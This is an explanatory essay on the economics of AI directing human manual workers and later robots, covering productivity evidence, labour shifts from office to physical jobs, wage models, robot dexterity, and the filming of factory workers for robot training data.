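Two welders might each finish 100 joints a day, but one makes a faulty joint 1% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. If a cooling system needs 100 sound joints, the first welder has a 37% chance of getting them all right and the second has a 90% chance, so the second produces about two and a half times as many working systems. An AI that caught faulty joints could therefore add more to production than figures for output per hour suggest. Reducing errors further would add little, since even a perfect welder would produce only about 10% more working systems than the second one. Inspection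 also reduces the benefit of accuracy, because a firm that finds a bad joint can usually repair it without scrapping the system.

Manheim acknowledged having no direct evidence of fat tails in manual work. A comment on *How much does performance differ between people* adds that a distribution can be mathematically heavy-tailed even if the people at the top don't produce much of the total. One example is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, a worker three standard deviations above the middle produces e^0.6, or 1.8, times as much as a typical worker, compared with 1.6 on an ordinary bell curve. Using a log-normal distribution would therefore change an estimate of 2 only slightly.

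If the tail were much fatter, it would also be harder for an AI to make an ordinary person work like the best workers, because rarer and more extreme workers are more likely to combine several unusual abilities. Someone replying to Manheim doubted that currently unproductive people could reach the top 0.1% even with ideal coaching, but thought the gains could be much larger if AI redesigned factories from scratch.

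### What experiments on management have found

Experiments avoid many of these problems because they measure the effect of improving a workplace. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the experiment. At some of them, chosen at random, they then spent four more months helping managers adopt routines such as recording defects, maintaining looms on schedule and tracking yarn. Productivity at these plants rose by about 17% in the first year.

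A plant would need seven successive gains of 17% to triple its productivity (1.17^7 ≈ 3.0). The Mumbai plants also had a lot of room to improve, because many lacked routines that are standard in well-run factories elsewhere.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that about nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison group. Plants often dropped a practice because a manager had left or the directors had no time for it. An AI manager would be less vulnerable to both problems, so its improvements might last longer and leave more room for further ones.

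The US government tried something closer to AI instruction during the Second World War. Its Training Within Industry programme taught supervisors to divide a job into steps, identify the key points in each, demonstrate them, watch the worker try and follow up. According to the programme's own figures, 86% of the firms it surveyed raised production by at least 25%. There was no comparison group, and war factories were gaining experience quickly anyway, so the training cannot account for the whole increase. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2022) examined the 11,575 firms that had applied to the programme and found that training had lasting benefits for firms' performance and also benefited companies in their supply chains. This is good evidence that clear instruction helps, but the gains were much smaller than a sixfold increase per worker.

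### What AI advice has added so far

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the best-known study of AI advice at work. It followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. A 2023 version of the paper reported an average gain of 14%, with a gain of 34% for novice and less skilled agents and almost none for the most experienced and skilled.

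This pattern supports part of Forethought's reasoning. The assistant was trained on earlier conversations, including those of the best agents, and it seems to have passed some of their methods on to newcomers. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. But the newcomers caught up with fairly experienced colleagues, not with the best agent in 740. The average gain was also less than half the gain for novices, because a workforce includes people who already know the job. Doubling output would take five successive gains of 15%.

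Call-centre agents work by typing, so the study doesn't show whether AI advice can improve manual skill. The trials of APEX, the surgical guidance system and the laboratory chatbots involved hands-on work, but none measured how much more an employee produced over months in a paid job. They also compared novices with other novices or with ordinary experienced workers, whereas Forethought's twofold gain requires typical workers to become as good as the very best.

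### The gap between measured and predicted gains

Combining the call centre's average gain of 15% with the Indian plants' gain of 17% would raise output per worker to about 1.35 times its original level (1.15 × 1.17). Using the novices' gain of 34% instead gives about 1.6 times. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different industries. To reach the sixfold increase in Forethought's estimate, output per worker would still have to rise more than fourfold from 1.35, or nearly fourfold from 1.6.

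Better AI could close some of that gap. The call-centre assistant was an early system that suggested text, which agents could ignore. Forethought assumes AI at the level of top human experts, but the consultants in India were experts too. The case for a much larger gain therefore depends mainly on how much more expert help AI could provide. Consultants visit for a few months and speak to managers, whereas an AI could watch every worker on every shift and keep looking for improvements for years. If it found another 17% each year, a plant would become three times as productive in seven years. That is possible, but the easiest improvements usually come first, and existing machines would limit the gains.

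Poorer countries might gain more. Forethought derived its worker estimate from differences between people doing similar jobs in rich countries. A reader suggested that a company in India could hire many low-skilled workers cheaply and use AI to make them highly productive. One author agreed that the estimate suits the United States better and might be too low elsewhere, though other obstacles might limit output there.

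Redesigning the work itself offers the largest gains. A pump that clicked into place would save the technician far more time than advice on tightening bolts faster. An AI could design such a pump and the tools for making it, but a factory would have to produce them, so these gains would arrive more slowly than gains from better instructions.

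## What happens when office workers move into physical jobs

The last factor in Forethought's estimate is a doubling of the manual workforce. Once AI does office work more cheaply than people can, office workers would look for physical jobs. Davidson and Hadshar write that this switch "could easily be another 2X", but they don't show a calculation. The size of the increase depends first on how many people already do manual work.

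### How many people could move

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) reports that about 30% of workers in the United States need to use their feet or legs in their jobs, 34% do not use a keyboard, and 44% work in manual occupations. The 44% figure is the most useful here because a narrower definition of manual work would count some people who already do it as available to start it.

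On the 44% figure, 44 of every 100 workers have manual jobs and 56 do not. Doubling the manual workforce would require 44 of those 56 to switch, or 79%. But the 56 include nurses, teachers and others who must be present to do their work. If 12 of them have such jobs, all the other 44 would have to switch. On the 30% figure, only 30 of the other 70 would have to switch, or 43%, so doubling looks easy largely because of how manual work is defined.

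Some office workers could not do the available work. Nearly a quarter of US workers are 55 or older. A 60-year-old accountant might inspect welds or drive a forklift, but few people of that age could start carrying plasterboard all day. In the government's 2019 National Health Interview Survey, 39% of American adults reported back pain in the previous three months. An AI system with a record of a worker's bad back could assign that person lighter tasks, but each site has a limited number.

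Others live too far from the new jobs. A new mine or power plant may be far from any large city, and only about one American in ten moves in a given year, usually within the same state. Many people would also prefer not to switch. In a 2024 survey by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, only about a quarter of respondents thought they would be better off working in a factory. Most of them had a job to compare it with, however, and someone whose profession had disappeared might answer differently.

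These groups overlap, so subtracting them all would count some people twice. If half of the 56 moved to manual work, the manual workforce would grow from 44 to 72, a factor of 1.6. Multiplying that by the sixfold gain per worker gives 9.8, close to the tenfold increase that Forethought suggests. A shortage of recruits in rich countries would therefore have little effect on the estimate. Poorer countries have fewer office workers to draw on. Where 70% of workers already do manual jobs, moving everyone else would enlarge the manual workforce by only 43%.

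### How quickly people have moved before

During the Second World War, US manufacturing employment rose from about 11 million in 1940 to 17.6 million in 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while millions of men were leaving for the armed forces. The average factory week also lengthened from about 38 hours to 45, and together these changes raised total factory hours by almost 90% in three years. Many recruits had never done industrial work, and firms got them started by dividing skilled jobs into simple steps, a method the Training Within Industry programme taught supervisors.

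Few of these recruits had given up office careers, though. In 1940 about 15% of the labour force was unemployed, and many women who joined the factories had not had paid jobs before. Others came from farms, so they moved from one kind of manual work to another. The war is good evidence that factories can absorb newcomers quickly, but weaker evidence that the whole manual workforce could double.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon notes that the number of machine tools in the United States doubled between 1940 and 1945, and that the government paid for almost all of the new ones. Even so, Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell during the war, as firms made unfamiliar products with inexperienced workers and often ran short of materials.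 AI direction might help with inexperience, but it could not fix material shortages.

Workers have adjusted much more slowly when they lost jobs in peacetime. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, reports that long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who lost jobs at struggling firms in the 1980s were still earning about 25% less, years later, than they would otherwise have earned. In *The China Shock* (2016), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American districts exposed to Chinese competition had lower wages and fewer people in work for at least a decade.

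Employers competed for the wartime recruits, whereas the Pennsylvania workers were looking for jobs in a depressed region. Office workers displaced by AI would be more like the recruits if they lost their jobs during a construction boom, and more like the Pennsylvania workers if they lost them before it began. Timing could therefore matter as much as training. Even in a boom, a former insurance clerk who learned to fit pumps from an AI might earn less than the salary she had built up over 20 years.

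### More workers with the same machines

Extra workers add less to output if they have to share the existing machines. Economists often describe this with the formula Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, where Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is total factor productivity. The exponents are round numbers, and in a competitive economy they would equal the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, here 40% and 60%.

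If L doubles while A and K stay the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. Each worker then produces 1.52 ÷ 2 = 0.76 times as much as before. In this formula, wages are proportional to output per worker, so they fall by 24%. They fall because two people now share the crane that one person used to have, not because anyone has become less skilled.

The sixfold gain from better workers and better firms can enter the formula in two ways. If AI direction raises total factor productivity sixfold, it gets more out of machines as well as people, and output rises 9.1-fold (6 × 1.52). If it only makes each worker as effective as six, effective labour rises 12-fold but output rises only 4.4-fold (12^0.6), because faster workers still have to wait for machines, as when a technician installing pumps needs a crane.

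The true effect may lie between these cases, because better organisation could get more out of both machines and people, while better instruction mainly makes individual workers more effective. If the threefold gain from better firms multiplies A and the twofold gain from better workers only makes labour more effective, output rises 6.9-fold (3 × 4^0.6), about 30% less than the tenfold rise that Forethought suggests.

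Night shifts would relax the limit. A lathe that runs for eight hours a day could run for 16 with a second crew. If every machine and building ran or was used for twice as many hours, doubling the workforce would double output. But chip factories and refineries already run day and night, and machines that run longer wear out sooner. If longer hours raised the effective amount of capital by only half, doubling the workforce would raise output to about 1.78 times its original level (1.5^0.4 × 2^0.6).

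The limit would be tighter if firms could not easily use more labour with each machine. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can. It is 1 in the formula above, so when labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to capital, firms use about 1% more labour per unit of capital. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, from the middle of a range of estimates for US manufacturing. If K and L both start at 1, the formula becomes Y = A × (0.4K^(−2/3) + 0.6L^(−2/3))^(−3/2). The table compares the results, each as a multiple of its starting value.

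| Change, with no new machines | Output, elasticity 1 | Pay per worker, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.6 | Pay per worker, elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many workers | 1.5 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| Twice as many workers and six times the total factor productivity | 9.1 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Twice as many workers, each as effective as six | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, pay doubles with the higher elasticity but halves with the lower one, because labour has become so plentiful relative to machines that most of the extra income goes to the machines' owners. With the lower elasticity, output could never quadruple without more machines or better use of them, however many workers arrived or however fast they became. The newcomers also have a large effect here. If each worker became as effective as six but nobody moved from an office, pay would rise by 17%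 instead of falling by half.

Binder's more basic objection is that such formulas combine barristers and bricklayers into one quantity, labour, and bulldozers and bridges into another, capital. But a site short of cranes cannot use spare office blocks instead. A single formula can therefore show that machines limit what extra workers add, but not which machines will run out first.

The stock of machines would also soon grow, since much of the work would be done mainly to build more of them. The calculations describe roughly the first year or two, before new equipment arrives in large amounts.

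### Whether physical workers would be paid more

Davidson and Hadshar think wages for physical work might rise, but say this is less clear if the supply of workers grows a lot. They add that pay differences might shrink if AI controlled people's movements closely enough to make them interchangeable.

The argument for higher pay starts from scarcity. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains that land was the scarce input in farming societies, and growing populations kept most people close to subsistence. Industry then made machines plentiful while the number of workers grew slowly, so labour became the scarce input and wages rose about 20-fold. Korinek expects AGI and robots to end this scarcity, because machines could then do the same work as people. But he thinks robots able to do any human task will probably take more than five years to develop. Until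 then, machine labour could grow without limit in offices but not on building sites.

Demand for physical work could also rise sharply in the investment boom that Binder expects, with factories hiring more people at first. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) likewise predicts that, at least in the near term, AI will probably complement workers instead of replacing them in sectors with physical constraints, such as construction and agriculture.

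Office workers displaced by AI would compete with existing workers for physical jobs. This would lower pay unless demand for labour grew faster than the number of workers, and many of the newcomers might accept much less than they used to earn. The outcome for existing builders depends on whether orders for new factories come before displaced office workers move into construction.

Experienced manual workers could earn less even if average pay rose. Suppose a fitter earns $40 an hour because she knows how to install pumps, and an untrained labourer earns $20. If AI instructions let the labourer do 90% as much as the fitter, an employer has no reason to pay the fitter twice as much. Pay might settle at around $33 for the fitter and $30 for the labourer, which raises the average from $30 to $31.50 but costs the fitter $7 an hour. She would keep a larger premium for work that depends on physical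 practice, such as welding in a confined space.

### Models in which intelligence is plentiful

Several economists have modelled economies in which AI is cheap and something else limits production. None of these models includes an AI that instructs manual workers, but they help to show what might happen to pay when people leave cognitive work.

Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers anything people can do virtually, and a physical sector, and assume that each needs the other. For a given set of arms, trucks and excavators, more intelligence reduces waste until the equipment is working at its limits, and after that it adds nothing. They call this intelligence saturation. It is a reason to doubt that better direction alone could multiply output many times.

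In one economic model, people move into the physical sector as AI takes over intelligence tasks. Cheap intelligence makes physical work more valuable, but crowding reduces what each additional worker can contribute. In the main simulation, which holds the amounts of AI and machinery fixed, wages first rise and then fall. Doubling the physical capital makes the early rise steeper and the peak higher. In another simulation, where automation takes five years and the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation period and level off later.

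Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's settings, the importance of machinery in physical production and the importance of the physical sector overall, to illustrate wages rising and then falling, so that pattern is less of a prediction than it may appear. When they raised the second setting from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rose throughout. Business Insider's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* reports Marinescu's warning that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks, but that threshold depends on similar choices. The model also lets people change sectors at no cost, which the Pennsylvania workers could not do.

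The share of people in physical work is worth watching because, under the main assumptions, automation can lower wages only if it increases that share. Kording and Marinescu infer from research on companies' use of AI that the share had changed little or even fallen by 2025. If so, the crowding into physical work had not yet begun.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and investment. It divides work into very small tasks and assumes that machines can do the simpler ones and only people can do the rest. In one scenario, AI suddenly automates a large share of tasks, as it might with office work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year of the simulation.

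Wages collapse because the economy does not yet have enough capital to do everything that machines can do. Some people therefore continue to do tasks that a machine could take over, and competition holds their pay down to what the machine would earn. Once investment has provided enough machines, everyone can move to the tasks that only people can do. Labour becomes scarce again, and wages grow with the economy.

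This sequence is almost the reverse of the boom that Binder expects, in which people are most in demand while machines are scarce. Part of the difference comes from how Korinek and Suh treat capital. In their main model, any machine can do any automatable task, so an old delivery van could serve as a data centre. In another version they examine, each task needs its own equipment. When AI suddenly becomes able to do new tasks, people still do them at first because nobody has built the equipment. Pay falls as the equipment arrives and recovers after it has displaced everyone from those tasks. Office workers would then move into physical jobs only as fast as companies could install chips, and employers there would have longer to absorb them.

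The nine-year figure follows from the chosen settings and is not a forecast. The model assumes, for example, that all workers can do the remaining tasks equally well. If those tasks were mostly physical and a third of former office workers could not do them, the average wage might recover while that third stayed poor.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead and assumes that AGI can do all work, including physical work through machines, given enough computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure. In his model, computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. People may still do it too, but nobody will pay them more than a computer would cost for the same work. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, although total wages still end up higher than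 before AGI.

Restrepo shows this last result by imagining that a group of workers leaves to live without AI. They could produce as much as they did before, so they would not accept less to stay. He notes that the argument fails if the group also needs something scarce, such as land. Machines would be just as scarce in the early years of an industrial boom, and builders who left would have to work without cranes. His result is therefore more reassuring about the long run than about the period of directed labour.

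How wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If nobody yet knows how to automate a task, wages move in jumps. People who do work that AI cannot yet do may earn a large premium, but they lose it once AI can do all their tasks. These two cases correspond roughly to the earlier disagreement about robots. If factories only need time to build enough machines, manual workers' pay might change smoothly, but if robots lack skill, a single advance in robotics could end an electrician's premium within months.

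How long such a premium could last depends on whether any physical task remains too expensive to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks to Restrepo's model. If computing power has an upper limit, people may keep some of these tasks because automating them costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, people are sure to remain essential only if at least one of these tasks is impossible to automate.

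AI direction would spread the pay premium for scarce skills among more people and make it smaller. In Restrepo's model, people can do only the tasks that suit their skills. An accountant cannot do wiring, so an electrician earns more when wiring is scarce. With an AI instructing him through an earpiece, the accountant might manage the simpler wiring within a week. The electrician's premium would then depend on jobs the accountant still could not do, such as finding a fault by touch behind a wall.

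## How robots would take over the remaining tasks

The electrician would keep her premium until a machine could find the fault behind the wall as cheaply as she can. Machines would take over other parts of her job sooner, because reading a meter is far easier to automate than threading a cable. Binder has tried to work out which physical tasks a growing robot economy would need, and which of these tasks machines could do.

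### The work that a growing industrial economy needs

He starts from the US input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

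Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot factory spends $30 on steel for every $100 of robots it makes, and a steelworks spends $20 on electricity for every $100 of steel. An order for $1,000 of robots then requires $300 of steel and, to make that steel, $60 of electricity. Tracing such links through every industry gives the full list of what the order needs. The order creates work for steelworkers and power-plant operators but none for hairdressers.

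Binder models an economy that uses its output to build more capacity. He keeps American production methods but replaces all human labour with equivalent robots and chips. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate this economy. It needs almost none of the work that waiters, teachers and lawyers do, so the difficulty of automating their jobs would not slow this kind of growth.

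He then breaks the remaining occupations into tasks using O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. He weights each activity by the number of people who perform it.

| Type of work | Share of the total | What could replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | about 53% | Software, or nothing |
| Operating machines such as cranes | 6% | Sensors, with an AI at the controls |
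| Measuring, inspecting and reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a small robot that carries them |
| Manual work in factories | about 16.5% | Robot arms and simple grippers |
| Manual work in the field | about 10.5% | Construction machines with arms |
| Manual maintenance and repair | about 6% | Robots with roughly human bodies |

The last three rows divide up the 33% of the work that needs movement and dexterity. About half of it is in factories, 32% in the field and 18% in maintenance and repair.

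These are shares of activities, which do not translate directly into shares of jobs. If an electrician spends a third of her day on manual work, automating the rest saves no labour while she still has to be on site all day. A firm could manage with one electrician instead of three only if she could do the manual part of all three jobs. An AI that directed her could help her do this by scheduling her visits and briefing her on each job. The task categories are also Binder's own, and another researcher might classify the tasks differently.

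### The likely order of replacement

Operating machines and taking measurements would probably be the first tasks automated, because most of the equipment exists. Komatsu and Caterpillar already sell haul trucks that drive themselves around mines, and Built Robotics runs autonomous excavators and pile-drivers on building sites. Sensors can take the readings that workers now collect from gauges on their rounds.

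Routine factory work would come next, since engineers can design a factory to suit its machines. Most of the cost of installing an industrial robot today is setup, according to Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped*. The arm repeats a fixed motion, so every part has to reach it in the same place and orientation. The Japanese company FANUC uses such arms to build robots in plants with very few people, and Xiaomi does the same with phones, but people have to reprogram the machines whenever the product changes. An AI that could see the part and work out the motion would remove much of the setup cost.

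Machines already do some factory tasks that seem to need a skilled hand. Automatic screwdriving stations detect crossed threads from the turning force, so they would have caught the bolt that the AI in the technician's earpiece missed. A person usually still feeds in the parts. Cloth and cable are harder to automate because they change shape as a machine handles them. Some manufacturers stiffen fabric with chemicals so that a robot can handle it like sheet metal. People still assemble almost all car wiring by hand.

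On construction sites, machines already do most of the digging and lifting. People join buried pipes, tie steel reinforcement, and guide hanging beams into place and bolt them. Binder considers this work coarse enough for robots, and suggests putting robotic arms on the kind of boom lift that now carries workers. Nobody sells such a machine, which he attributes to a lack of software capable of running it. But he did not assess the construction tasks one by one, so his argument about them is much less well supported than his argument about factories.

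Maintenance and repair would probably take longest to automate. Breakdowns are irregular, and the faulty part is often in a cramped space. Better design could reduce this work. Data centre builders already install power rooms assembled and tested in a factory, and airlines swap out failed units and repair them on a bench. If the technician's cooling pump slid onto pins and locked in place, a fairly crude robot could change it. Older buildings would still need people, so two electricians with the same training might lose their work years apart, depending on the age of the equipment they look after.

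*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) gives a similar order. It scores 19,000 O*NET tasks on features such as how much tacit knowledge they need and how much data exists about them. Management and science are the most exposed to AI, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. This is only partly independent support, because Schaal uses the same database and assumes that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines.

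### The dispute over hands

The order matters less if robots never get good enough hands. Brooks points out in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that after more than 60 years of research, the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, with suction cups as the main alternative. Nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

Brooks also thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla plan to teach their robots from videos of people at work, which contain no information about force or touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its skin. Supporters of the video approach often cite speech recognition, where computers learned from huge numbers of recordings. Brooks replies that this worked because engineers had first processed the sound with techniques from telephony, which preserved the information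 a listener needs.

Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and he complains that investors ask why he doesn't build humanoids. But his factual claims about robot hands are easy to check, and Binder agrees that no robot hand matches a human one.

Binder denies that this matters much for production. People farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable. People with numb fingertips become clumsy but can still lift a full glass. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. He reasons that if a person can do a job through a crude device, the device is adequate and a machine lacks only the control. A machine also doesn't have to grip a tool, since engineers can bolt the tool to its arm.

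The prosthesis is a weaker example than it seems, because the wearer feels some of the load through the cable and her shoulder harness, and can brace herself with the rest of her body. Remote operation is better evidence, since the operator often has only a picture, but it tends to be slow. Most of the recorded demonstrations involve light household and tabletop tasks, and few show a robot using tools or pushing hard.

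Brooks and Binder are partly answering different questions. Brooks disputes the claim that one humanoid robot could step into any manual job and do it as well as a person. Binder's argument requires only enough different machines to run mines, factories and building sites, and he accepts that robots would be unable to do some tasks for a while. He thinks the hardest are those people do without seeing their hands, such as reaching behind a flange to fit a connector. Brooks's argument about touch is also strongest for these tasks.

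### What robots have learned from video

Brooks illustrated his case with 15 tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson had proposed as a robot Olympics, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within a few months of Holson's list, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of the tasks using cameras and simple grippers. The demonstrations don't show how often the robots fail, but they do show robots completing tasks that had been thought to be out of reach. Holson then published a harder list, which no robot had completed when Binder wrote about it in 2026.

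There is also direct evidence that video without touch data can help teach a robot to use its fingers. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model at NVIDIA on 20,854 hours of first-person human video, with software estimating the position of each hand. They then added about 50 hours of people and four hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks. They tested the model on a robot whose hands had 22 movable joints, using five tasks that included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average success rate was 54% higher than with a model that had skipped the first stage of training. Performance rose steadily as the amount of human video increased from 1,000 hours to 20,000.

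The robot still needed 20 to 100 demonstrations of each job, which people gave by controlling it remotely. So the video made a small amount of robot data more useful, but did not replace it.

A second experiment gives Brooks more support. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, errors in predicting where the wrist should go fell by about a fifth, but errors in predicting the fingers did not fall consistently. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because human and robot hands differ too much and because software misjudges finger positions in the video.

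In a simulated kitchen, the extra video raised the success rate of one type of model from 38.3% to 43.8% and of another from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so a gain of five or six points could be due to chance, though it is somewhat reassuring that both types improved. The experiment also used less than a tenth as much video as Zheng and colleagues did. More video might still help robots learn finger movements, but arm movements appear much easier to learn from video.

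### Humanoids in factories built for people

Humanoid robots are still rare. The Chinese company Unitree shipped just over 5,000 in 2025, and Figure and 1X have opened factories that can each make around 10,000 a year. Amazon runs more than a million robots, but most of them move goods around its warehouses and are not humanoid. Some humanoids also carry containers in warehouses, but their abilities remain limited.

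Like Forethought, Policy Gradients expects humanoid robots to be useful mainly in existing factories, as "transition labor". The article compares this with the arrival of electric motors. Factory owners first put a motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could rearrange the factory floor. Similarly, humanoids might replace directed workers one for one in old plants, while new plants might use machines of other shapes and need neither humanoids nor directed workers.

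The price of a humanoid is less of an obstacle than its reliability. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked at half a person's speed, it would save $15 an hour, or $2,520 a week, and would take 12 weeks. But if it also broke down every week and each repair cost $2,600, it would never pay for itself. Lee's worry about robots wearing out could therefore be justified even if robots were very cheap.

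Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. His view of hands is therefore close to Binder's. Unlike Binder, he doubts that reliable robot bodies are near, but he would take rapid growth in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong.

### How far output could grow with a few tasks left

Binder's 20-fold growth with one task in 20 left to people follows a general rule. If people do a share s of the work, and everyone can switch to it, output can grow to 1/s times its starting level before labour runs short. If people kept all the manual work in the table, 33% of the total, output could triple. If robots then took over the factory work, the limit would rise to about six times the starting level, and if only maintenance and repair were left to people, to about 17 times. Binder guesses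 that engineers today could not automate a few per cent of the work. If that share were 3%, the limit would be about 33 times.

The calculation holds only if the freed workers can do the remaining task. If five of 100 workers already did it, and only half of the other 95 could learn it or were willing to move, the equivalent of 52.5 people would do it instead of 100, and output could grow 10.5-fold. If the newcomers also worked at half the speed of the original five, output could grow only about sixfold.

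That limit is much lower, but an economy that kept doubling would reach it less than two doublings before it reached 20-fold growth. Binder also expects that engineers would have automated the last tasks by the time output had grown 20-fold, and the lower limit would give them less time to do so.

Newcomers would probably struggle with the tasks that stay with people longest. These would be the ones that are hardest for robots, such as fitting a connector hidden from both the worker and the camera. An AI could give little feedback on such work, so its direction would help newcomers least with these tasks. Experienced fitters might therefore stay in demand after most other manual workers had lost their advantage. Newcomers could still take over the easier tasks, leaving the fitters free for the hard ones.

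### Whether a thousand people would be enough

The other difficulty is distance. When Cotra and Lee discussed how many people an AI economy would need, Lee expected tens of millions, mainly because of distance, while Cotra thought thousands might be enough.

If machines do 99% of the work at a mine that used to employ 300 people, the remaining 1% keeps three people busy full time. At a remote pumping station that used to need one person, the remaining 1% takes 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. But if faults there need immediate attention, someone has to be on call for all 168 hours of the week, which takes about 4.2 people. Five million such sites would need 21 million people, which is within Lee's range, even though they would have almost nothing to do.

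If repairs could wait a day, one crew could look after 50 stations and the total would drop to 420,000. Spare pumps would make that delay possible, as would robots that could keep a station running until the crew arrived. The number of people needed depends on how many places need someone quickly, which is hard to infer from the share of work that machines can do.

Lee and Cotra disagree partly because they have economies of different sizes in mind. Lee is thinking of a modern civilisation with all its products, whereas Cotra is asking what AI systems would need to sustain themselves. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so if people did 1% of the work in an economy that size, it would need 35 million of them. An AI population that lived on the work of 10 million robots would need only about 100,000. Cotra's estimate of thousands of people also implies that they would do closer to 0.1%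 of the work than 1%.

Lee adds that an AI would not depend on a very small number of human workers for long. If it needed only a thousand bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. People would stay necessary only if there were too many tasks for such expensive robots.

The number of people needed on call during Binder's 20-fold growth depends on how the economy expands. Twenty times as many mines would need 20 times as many people on call, but a few enormous mines might need hardly more than today's mines do, so planners who were short of workers would have a reason to build enormous ones.

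### Workers who record their own jobs

The cameras on directed workers would also supply training data for robots, with each movement linked to the instruction before it and a judgement of the result. Yuan and colleagues found that models learned more from clips showing one complete action with a detailed description than from uncut recordings or clips with two-word labels. Film of a worker closing a red valve, paired with the instruction to close it, is similar to the first kind of clip.

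Varied video also helped. Training on a single collection of human video produced wrist errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as training on a similar amount from several sources, although the two set-ups also used different robot data. Directed workers on thousands of sites would film many different tools and rooms.

Directed workers would also record a lot of video. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that the developers of one model, Dyna-2, used a million hours of human video. A million workers would record that much in an hour, and a billion hours in 125 eight-hour days. Most of the footage would be repetitive, and adding more helps less as the total grows. Zheng and colleagues found that each doubling of the video reduced a model's error in predicting human hand movements by about the same amount, so each improvement of that size took twice as much new footage as the last.

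Companies have already begun filming people at work for this purpose. *IndEgo* (2025) presented 197 hours of footage of participants performing industrial tasks in a dedicated facility. *Zeva-Ego* (2026) describes Egocentric-10K, a public collection of 10,000 hours from real factories. In December 2025 the American firm Build AI released 100,000 hours, according to Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*. Scroll also cites an estimate that robotics laboratories will spend between $1.5 billion and $50 billion over two to three years on 100 million to 1 billion hours of footage.

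Much of the filming takes place in India, where labour is cheap and factories are large. Pay varies widely. Dar's *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs* cites a report that some factory workers receive 250 to 350 rupees (about $2.60 to $3.70) an hour for recording, roughly three to four times the hourly wage of a tailor whom reporters interviewed near Delhi. A Guardian investigation of six factories in five states, summarised in Dagens' *Cameras strapped to factory workers’ heads*, found that the factories did not pay workers separately for footage that technology firms later bought, though one worker said they sometimes got a soft drink.

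Consent also varies. Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) describes people who knew what they were agreeing to. One of them, a tailor with her own shop, had worn a camera for pay for about a week after the company told her that a robot might one day do her job. In the factories the Guardian reported on, management generally gave permission, and none of the seven technology firms the newspaper interviewed said that they had asked workers directly.

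The Wire's investigation *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back*, first published by openDemocracy, gives the fullest account of how workers reacted. It draws on interviews with 20 people at two clothing factories near Delhi, where the start-up Egolab supplied head cameras in March and April 2026. Nobody told the workers what the footage was for. Some of them opened the cameras, played the memory cards on their phones and found that the devices had recorded their conversations as well as their hands. Egolab states in its documents that workers volunteer and can withdraw at any time. Its head of business operations told Scroll that the company had obtained consent "in our own way".

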